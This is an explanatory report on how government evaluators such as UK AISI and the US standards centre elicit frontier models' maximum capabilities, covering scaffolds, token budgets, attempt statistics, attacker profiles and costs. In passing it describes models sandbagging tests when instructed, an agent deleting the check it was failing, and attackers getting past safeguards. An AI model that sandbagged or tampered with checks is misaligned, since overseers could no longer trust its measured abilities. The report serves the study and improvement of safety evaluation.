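# What governments need to draw out the full capabilities of frontier AI models

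## Capability elicitation and the government bodies that do it

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can, whether through better instructions, added tools, more computing time or further training. Governments do it to learn whether a new frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. Evaluators cannot determine this by inspecting the model, so they give it tasks and count how many it completes. The count can vary widely depending on how they run the test.

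A case from late 2025 shows how widely scores can vary with the software used to run a model. A team at Princeton University maintains the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI systems on hard tests. In one of these tests, CORE-Bench, the system receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, scored 42% inside CORE-Agent, the software the team used for every model. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. After three days of checking, the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the score had risen to 78%. Regrading eight answers by hand and dropping one broken task brought it to 95%. Only the rise from 42% to 78% came from elicitation,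 because the rest came from correcting the grading.

Nor did the better result cost more. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* puts the full run at about $87, while its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives $169 for the run with CORE-Agent. The team's scores for four Anthropic models, before the grading repairs, were these:

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
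| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

An official who had seen only the CORE-Agent results would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was weaker than the older Opus 4.1. Claude Code also made Opus 4.1 perform worse, so evaluators can't choose one piece of software and use it for every model. The team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

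### What a model is, and what evaluators can change

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A computer uses the weights and a piece of text to predict the next token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word, and generates text by repeating this step. The weights are set during training, when the computer predicts tokens across an enormous amount of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand, so they, like everyone else, must test the model to find out what it can do.

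Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as worked solutions to security problems. Companies use it to make a raw text predictor follow instructions and to make it decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Refusal training changes how the model responds when someone asks for help with a weapon, but it doesn't reliably remove the model's ability to help. Developers can keep a helpful-only version, without the refusals, for testing. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, outsiders can fine-tune it themselves.

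A scaffold is the software around a model. In a simple scaffold, the model reads the task and proposes an action, such as a command to type. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. More elaborate scaffolds give the model a web browser, notes that survive a long task, or a second copy of the model to criticise its plans. CORE-Agent and Claude Code are scaffolds. People call a model running in a scaffold an agent.

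Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task. An evaluator can increase it by letting the model reason at greater length, take more steps, or try again from scratch. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten will therefore succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that misreads a task will often misread it again, so the gain is usually smaller. Whether the 10% or the 65% is the relevant figure depends on the threat being evaluated. The 65% is relevant for a hacker who can see immediately whether an attack has worked and who loses nothing by failing.

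### From task to score

To test whether a model can break into a computer system without human help, evaluators first need suitable tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, makes heavy use of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target system. The tasks must be hard enough that some models fail but easy enough that some pass. Evaluators also need a baseline, such as the success rate of human experts, to interpret the results.

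Next, evaluators split the tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, recommends three separate groups: two to five tasks for free experimentation, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% that the evaluators leave untouched until the final run. Keeping the groups separate matters more than the exact percentages, which are a rule of thumb. If evaluators adjust a prompt until it works on particular tasks, they partly fit the prompt to those tasks, and the score on them will overstate the model's ability.

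Most elicitation happens during tuning, and much of it consists of reading transcripts to find out why the model failed. METR (2024), a non-profit research group that tests frontier models, advises evaluators to treat failures according to their cause. Some failures are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget unused. A small fix works for these across tasks, so evaluators should correct them even in the final run, or count the run as a success. Other failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce these during tuning but not correct them afterwards. A middle group consists of habits that help on one task and hurt on another, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget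 runs out. METR presented the scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with it.

For the final run, the evaluators fix the settings and try each task several times. A program can check whether the agent found the flag. Another language model usually grades written answers using a marking scheme from experts, and the evaluators compare its marks with human marks on a sample. The evaluators then read more transcripts, because a raw score can be too high or too low. It may be too high because the agent looked up the answer online or deleted the check that it was failing, or too low because the company hosting the model served a degraded version.

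In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out three levels of testing effort. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including reporting, and give low confidence that they have captured the model's best performance. If they turn up something worrying, a second level adds manual elicitation and some expert probing over another week or two. The third level uses full expert teams, and sometimes trials on human volunteers, and can take several weeks. The weakness of this sequence is that if limited elicitation misses an ability at the first level, nothing triggers the second. AISI listed as an open question how far automated tests can substitute for the more intensive ones.

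### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluator got a model to do and what a given attacker could get it to do. If the evaluator's agent completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks and a criminal group could reach 70% with the same model, the gap is 30 points. If the attacker is a lone amateur who could reach only 25%, the evaluator has already elicited more than that attacker could. The gap therefore depends on both the evaluator and the attacker, but the evaluator knows only its own score because attackers don't publish theirs.

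The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed an "evaluation-capability gap" among the subjects that the new institute (AISI) might study. A year later, AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

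The benefit of a better scaffold varies widely. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on the same general research tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst if runs spoiled by a software defect are excluded, and 14 points higher if they are counted as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. One of the three scaffolds also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the variation.

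By contrast, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code did no better than METR's ordinary scaffolds with Opus 4.5, the same pairing that had almost doubled the score at Princeton. The tasks were different, so both results can be right. Plausibly, a specialised tool adds a lot when the evaluator's own scaffold suits the model badly, and little when the evaluator has already adapted that scaffold to the model. But evaluators can't tell which case applies without trying the alternatives. For that reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish a capability score as a lower bound, together with the conditions under which they obtained it.

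NAAIMES uses "elicitation" more broadly, to mean reaching whatever level of performance an evaluation is about, which may be that of typical use rather than the maximum. Here the term means reaching maximum performance, because that is what matters for dangerous abilities.

Safeguard tests are easy to confuse with capability elicitation. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make a model comply with a request that its maker wants it to refuse. A model that politely refuses to answer a question about a toxin passes this test. In a capability test, the same refusal is a spurious failure, because the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model could have answered correctly. A government that mistakes the refusal for inability could be proved wrong when someone gets round the safeguard. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that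 AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

A propensity test measures how a model tends to behave when it has a choice, for example how often an agent cheats on a task. A propensity to sandbag, or perform below its ability on a test, can make a model's capability score too low. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when instructed to, but saw no evidence that they did so without being instructed to. That finding is over a year old and concerns weaker models than today's.

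### The state evaluators

AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The UK's technology department had one AI researcher when the institute's first chair joined the government in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By late 2025 it had studied over 30 frontier systems. It is not a regulator and doesn't decide whether a company may release a model. It wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which Starace used for the scaffold experiment.

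The American counterpart began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered that AI be called "Super Intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*), and the center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has also worked with UK AISI to test the Chinese model Kimi K3 for hacking ability.

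The US center's present standing is unclear. In November 2026, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It cited two former officials who said that staff were now instructed to report informally to a White House office. Later that month, however, the center released a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on it.

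Classified work requires help from other agencies. NIST says CAISI's duties include coordinating with the US intelligence community on evaluation methods and on the tests themselves. That community includes the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computer systems, so its staff know firsthand what a capable attacker does.

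The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's legal rules for general-purpose models, so unlike AISI and CAISI, it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice for these models requires evaluations that others can reproduce and whose results hold outside the test.

These bodies meet in a network that ten members set up in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the UK would coordinate it. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions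 in AI measurement* (2026) presented the network's first best-practice document, which is the source of the three-way split of tasks.

The document is useful on prompts, settings and record-keeping, but it covers only automated question-and-answer tests. It leaves out agents, safeguard testing, propensity and trials with human users, so it would not cover the CORE-Bench case, where the result depended on the scaffold. The members have said that their next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

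## What it means to match an attacker's effort

A capability test can show that a model can do something, but not that it can't. If an agent breaks into a test system even once, without cheating, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. This is a problem for governments because officials most want assurance that a model can't do something dangerous. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety, and that no amount of investment was likely to change this soon, as Zhang reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

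The case for matching attackers is an attempt to learn something from failed tests anyway. It goes like this:

1. A test result is a lower bound on what the model can do.
2. A failure to find an ability is reassuring only if the testers tried at least as hard as the attackers of concern would.
3. Attackers differ enormously in how hard they can try.
4. Evaluators should therefore describe the attackers they have in mind before they test, and set their own effort by that description.

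A failed test shows little about attackers who would put in much more effort than the testers did. If a locksmith fails to open a safe in ten minutes, the owner learns something about burglars with similar time and tools, but very little about a gang with a drill and a whole weekend. A weak test is still informative when the model fails by a wide margin. A model that can't finish beginners' exercises probably won't take over a power company's network for any attacker. But when a model gets most of the way and then stalls, which is now the more usual case for frontier models, more effort might well be enough for it to succeed.

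### The parts of effort

Elicitation effort consists of skill, time, computing power, access to the model, and special assets such as secret data. UK AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill with elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. Zhang proposes six attributes, which also cover organisation, infrastructure, money and how long the attacker can keep going. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had earlier sorted the people who might steal a model's weights into five tiers, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier, for example, covers one person with security skills who has personal equipment, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

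The table sketches three attackers. The entries are illustrations, not measurements.

| Part of effort | Lone novice | Criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Uses published prompts and tools | Builds its own scaffolds, fine-tunes open-weight models | Has specialists in both hacking and machine learning |
| Time | Days or weeks | Months, if the work pays | Years |
| Computing power | A subscription | Whatever the expected profit justifies | Government data centres |
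| Access | Public interface, open-weight models | The same, plus stolen accounts | The same, plus perhaps stolen weights |
| Special assets | None | Stolen passwords, malware from earlier crimes | Undisclosed software flaws, classified data |

The parts of an attacker's effort interact. Knowledge of a subject helps an attacker write good prompts and judge the answers, and without that judgement extra attempts may be useless. A novice with 200 different laboratory protocols, for example, has no easy way to tell which is right, so for that attacker a model's typical answer matters more than its best one.

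An evaluator that is slightly behind an attacker on every factor may be far behind overall. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example in which a test setup retains 90% of a model's performance on each of nine factors, such as tools, scaffold and reasoning settings. If the losses multiply, the test captures only 39% of what the model could do. The true loss may be smaller, because strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. Readers often can't check for these shortfalls because papers don't report the settings used. Among the academic papers on reasoning models whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined, only 21% disclosed whether the model's reasoning was switched on.

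### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 82% chance of seeing only failures (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). An attacker with the same model, scaffold and skill who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98).

Ten failures in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. At that rate, the chance of ten straight failures is 5%, since solving (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.26. Ruling out a rate of 2% would take 149 straight failures. When *n* is large, *n* straight failures give an upper bound of about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that companies should publish this upper bound instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs, because doing so requires nothing extra of them.

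Matching the attacker's number of attempts is a minimum, because testers can fail every time and the attacker may still be likely to succeed. If the testers also try 200 times and always fail, they have ruled out success rates above 1.5% per attempt. But at 1.5%, an attacker with 200 attempts would still succeed 95% of the time. The 200 failures amount to one failed attack, which is weak evidence about the next. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance is below 10%, the testers would need about 5,700 straight failures, or 28 times the attacker's number of attempts.

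All these figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead one approach in fifty always works and the others never do. The average success rate is still 2%, but testers who pick one approach and repeat it 200 times have only a 2% chance of seeing a success. An attacker who changes approach each time is almost certain to find the one that works. Kaur gives a rough correction for this kind of repetition. If attempts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about 29% as much information as independent attempts, so 200 attempts count as roughly 59.

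Learning also violates the assumption. An expert who adjusts each attempt based on the last may fail for two weeks and then succeed repeatedly, so early failures are a poor guide to later results. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial would need a different person, or at least a new campaign that carries nothing over from the first.

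Skilled testing may be worth its apparent expense because one good campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of automated prompts. If a team would raise the alarm in 90% of campaigns against a dangerous model and 10% of campaigns against an acceptable one, a single campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to provide as much evidence if the dangerous model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable model to one in 2,000. But if the team raised the alarm in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, a campaign would provide very little evidence. These rates are illustrative, and real teams would have to measure their own.

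They can measure the 90% by running the campaign on a positive control, a model they already know has the ability. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed with them. That success rate would be about the most direct evidence a government evaluator could have that its effort is adequate. A team that can't find an ability known to be there should not report that another model lacks it. The method will overstate the team's success rate if the model under test is sandbagging and the reference model is not.

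### Objections to the standard

It may be unreasonable to ask evaluators to match an attacker's effort, because they have advantages that attackers lack. A developer can give them a helpful-only model, and they don't have to hide. They can also ask the company's engineers which scaffold suits the model, and METR expected in 2024 that companies would have significantly better agents than the basic ones it supplied. An evaluator with all of this might match a criminal group's results in a fraction of the hours, so it seems better to compare the results each side could reach than the hours they put in. But this applies only to evaluators who actually get such access. Attackers also have the advantage of choosing their targets. An evaluator measures success on a fixed set of tasks, while a criminal can try a thousand companies and needs the agent to work against only one.

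A more serious difficulty is that attackers outnumber evaluators and have more time. AISI's fullest tests took several weeks in 2024, whereas people can work on a released model for as long as it remains useful. If a hundred groups each have an independent 2% chance of getting a model to do something catastrophic within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. In practice, the groups also learn from each other. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that once someone publishes the recipe for a scaffold, it spreads freely. The description of the attackers therefore has to cover everyone likely to try over the model's useful life, including the luckiest and the best informed. A government team can't put in that many hours, but it can follow what the public discovers. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public rankings of agents, code-sharing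 sites and social media for new techniques, and then test again.

Retesting matters because elicitation techniques keep improving after the first test. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues studied this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Goemans and colleagues cite that work for the finding that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The models involved are long out of date, so the number is of mostly historical interest. Goemans and colleagues sort the gains available today by where they come from:

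- **More test-time compute.** DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- **Better systems around the model**, such as scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow job. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a spying campaign.
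- **Restricted assets**, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or a government's own testing range.

Evaluators can prepare for some of these gains better than others. Performance tends to rise with test-time compute along a fairly regular curve, so they can measure part of the curve and extrapolate. Gains from a clever new scaffold are harder to predict. Only a few attackers have restricted assets, but the gains from those assets are nearly impossible to estimate from outside, and a civilian institute can't test for them without help from an agency that holds such assets.

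One reply is that the underlying model still sets the limit. Goemans and colleagues concede that the most impressive scaffolds have run on models at or near the frontier, but argue that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level even if the best achievable result does not improve. This matters for setting a testing standard because the number of capable attackers changes after the test even when the model stays the same.

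A usable standard has to limit how much effort it requires of evaluators. With enough expert help, the experts would be doing the task instead of the model, and enough further training would produce a different model. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than trying to find its absolute ceiling. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would have to meet whatever standard applies, and matching a described attacker is easier than reaching a ceiling. I don't think this undermines the argument, since nobody can test to a ceiling that keeps moving.

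But an evaluator who uses a limited standard must name the attackers the test does not cover. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026 when, according to Zhang, it acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

### Safety margins

Evaluators can't match every attacker exactly, but they can leave a safety margin by acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a company decides it needs stronger safeguards once attackers could get a model to complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If it thinks attackers might do 20 percentage points better than its own testers, it should add them when its testers reach 30%.

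The EU's code of practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that match the abilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories must also take account of gaps and limitations in their evaluations when they set their safety margin, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains.

Choosing the size of the margin is the hard part. Changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score at Princeton by 36 points, more than a 20-point margin would have covered. An evaluator could base its margin on its own record by retesting older models with current methods and measuring how far their scores rise. The margin should also depend on what the developer can still do after release. A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards or withdraw it when a retest goes badly. Nobody can recall an open-weight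 model, so its margin has to cover all the improvements people will make for as long as they use it.

### What evaluators and companies have written down

In July 2025, UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in the form of a checklist, after spending two months aligning its teams' methods. Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis and run a small pilot. During the experiment, they look for gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They then report the results in a common format, including the techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

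The protocol addresses AISI's finding that elicitation methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. AISI also uses the experiments to estimate what different attackers could achieve. A team can compare a model's score under simple prompting with its score in a multi-agent scaffold that only a well-funded group could afford to run. But AISI's public summary gives no budget, number of hours or level of skill for any kind of attacker. It explains how to run an elicitation experiment well, but not how much elicitation is enough. The NAAIMES guidance adds that evaluators should record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and any attempts they made to get past them.

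AI companies face the same question in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which they set out how they will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company justified its elicitation as thorough enough to match potential attackers:

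| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 0% |

The scores involve judgement and measure what companies have put in writing, so a company may test better or worse than its score suggests. Even the frameworks that scored well are somewhat vague. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that they need to match realistic attackers, but neither gave quantities. The frameworks scored lower on accounting for changes over time. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on explaining how they allow for improvements made after training, and ten scored 10% or less on tracking outside changes such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of elicitation.

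Zhang collected the frameworks' descriptions of attackers as of April 2026. Many used terms such as "expert", "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for weapons or hacking. Magic, a coding company, gave the most specific description: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Yet Magic is among the companies that scored zero for matching attackers' elicitation, because it did not commit to testing at the level of the attacker it described.

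Vague descriptions of attackers leave testers to make decisions that can determine the result. Zhang asks whether a model's score should count success within five attempts or within a hundred, given the attacker's time and money. The agent that succeeds 2% of the time would score 10% with five attempts and 87% with a hundred. Anthropic reported five-attempt results for some weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute. Five attempts may be reasonable for a novice who can't tell which answer is right, but would be far too few for a group that can check its results automatically. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no descriptions of attackers, although they can't withdraw a model if they have underestimated one.

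## Computing power for testing

Evaluators usually stop an agent once it has used a fixed number of tokens. If it hasn't solved the task by then, they record a failure, although they know only that it hadn't succeeded yet. Statisticians call such results censored, like the survival times of patients who are still alive when a five-year study ends. A low score under a tight cap therefore doesn't show that the agent would fail with more tokens, and an attacker with a bigger budget may get it to succeed.

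Evaluators can check whether the token cap limited the score by raising it and plotting the share of tasks solved against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound. If the curve is flat by then, more tokens probably won't help, at least with that scaffold.

### What happened when AISI raised the cap

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, published such a test in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested frontier models released up to November 2025 on its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so both used software that let the agent keep track of a longer history.

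Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens gained about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many additional tokens. The samples were large enough to show this trend but too small to give precise success rates.

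McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at whether the pattern held outside hacking. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and added AISI's existing results from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. All six models used the same simple scaffold and could keep submitting new answers. In half of the runs the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it got only an acknowledgement. The table gives the average gain from extending the usual budget, or the top of the usual range:

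| Benchmark | Usual tokens per run | Extended to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

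The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Still, a reader who saw only the usual scores could not have told which of the five were nearly complete. McFadyen and colleagues also checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks and the hacking ones, and found that 42 didn't state the token cap.

AISI's two longest hacking tests run on simulated networks. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower has seven steps. In both, the agent starts with a foothold inside the network, and no one defends the network. In AISI's first results, from March 2026, progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, with no plateau up to 100 million. No model finished the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*,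 published in July.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The claim that there is no plateau now needs qualifying, because McFadyen and colleagues found that only three of five models were still improving on the 32-step network at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off because it got stuck early, and Mythos Preview had levelled off when it was already completing most of the steps.

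### Where extra compute did not help

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit, but a model giving medical advice has no such check. The results from Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. Further attempts raised the score by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when it wasn't.

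HealthBench is the closest of the seven to the advice that someone making a biological weapon might want, but its results are weak evidence that token caps matter less for biology than for hacking. The models had no tools, and a small, old model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers and may have missed improvements. Separate attempts also helped where longer ones didn't. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same budget among ten independent runs and counted the best answer, the share of HealthBench questions with a good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Only someone able to recognise the best of the ten answers would benefit.

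The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already generous. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. When models received feedback, running out of tokens caused 39% of the failures on TerminalBench but only 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In nearly all the other failures, the model had begun to repeat the same answer. More tokens won't fix that, though a better scaffold might.

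For new models, many short attempts are also a poor substitute for a few long ones. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with their budget split among ten runs than with all of it in one. An evaluator who needs many attempts to rule out rare successes therefore needs enough computing power to keep each attempt long.

### The cap in AISI's trend line

AISI knowingly uses a low token cap for its best-known statistic, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes with a given reliability, here 80%. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. It says that without the cap, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon, because the tasks are too short to make them fail. The longest task took an expert 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. The cap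 also keeps results comparable across models.

AISI's July estimates for larger token budgets showed how much this choice matters. For frontier models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the suite as AISI described it in May, so it depends heavily on the fitted curve. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that used the capped trend to plan its defences would therefore underestimate how soon an attacker willing to pay for longer runs could have a given ability.

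On average, a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because they need more tokens, and those tasks tend to matter most for judging danger. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The relationship is loose, however, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens.

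### What a thorough test costs

With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's averages went from under $1 for easy challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. A suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would therefore cost

100 × 10 × $10 = $10,000.

Trying three scaffolds and two versions of the instructions would bring the cost to $60,000. An institute with UK AISI's budget of £66 million a year could afford that even if it tested a new model every month.

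Ruling out rare successes is much more expensive. Ruling out a 2% success rate on a single task takes 149 straight failures, which cost about $1,500 at $10 a run. For the 32-step network, where McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 a run, the same number of runs could cost $12,000. Showing that an attacker with 200 attempts would very probably fail takes about 5,700 straight failures, which cost about $57,000 for an ordinary task and up to $456,000 for the network. An institute could afford this for a few tasks but not for a whole suite.

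Attackers can also put their entire budget into one target. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes what this can achieve. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. One researcher, with a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this kind of cryptography, had several copies of Mythos Preview work on it together. After about 60 hours and $100,000 of usage, the copies had found an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. One copy had rejected the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

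The same $100,000 would pay for ten full runs of the 100-task suite, with no single attempt costing more than about $60. A suite like that measures what a model can do against many targets at low cost, but gives little information about what it could do to a single target that someone badly wanted to break.

The HAWK figure, however, excludes the cost of failed searches. Anthropic also looked for weaknesses in several other ciphers and found only small improvements in some of them, so the average cost of a comparable result is probably higher.

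A second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, also cost about $100,000, and it shows that tokens alone aren't enough. In the first runs, the model wrote that the problem was hopeless and stopped. It found the attack only after a researcher sent a few short messages telling it to look for new ideas, and it wrote a billion tokens in the process. An evaluator who had recorded the first runs as failures would have missed the ability. Checking the result then took two researchers nearly a month, and token budgets don't account for that time.

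### Querying, hosting and fine-tuning

The costs above apply to models that a company runs on its own computers and charges for by the token. An evaluator needs money and permission to query these models, but very little hardware.

Running an open-weight model requires chips with enough memory to hold it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. An evaluator can rent the chips. CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on newer Nvidia chips in a commercial cloud. It first reproduced one of the developer's published scores to make sure a faulty set-up wasn't holding the model back.

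In that test, CAISI allowed 1 million tokens per task on its hacking benchmark and 500,000 on a software benchmark, compared with AISI's 50 million. The comparison is only approximate because CAISI gave different kinds of token different weights in its count. Even so, the difference is large enough that CAISI's scores may be well below what the model could do with longer runs.

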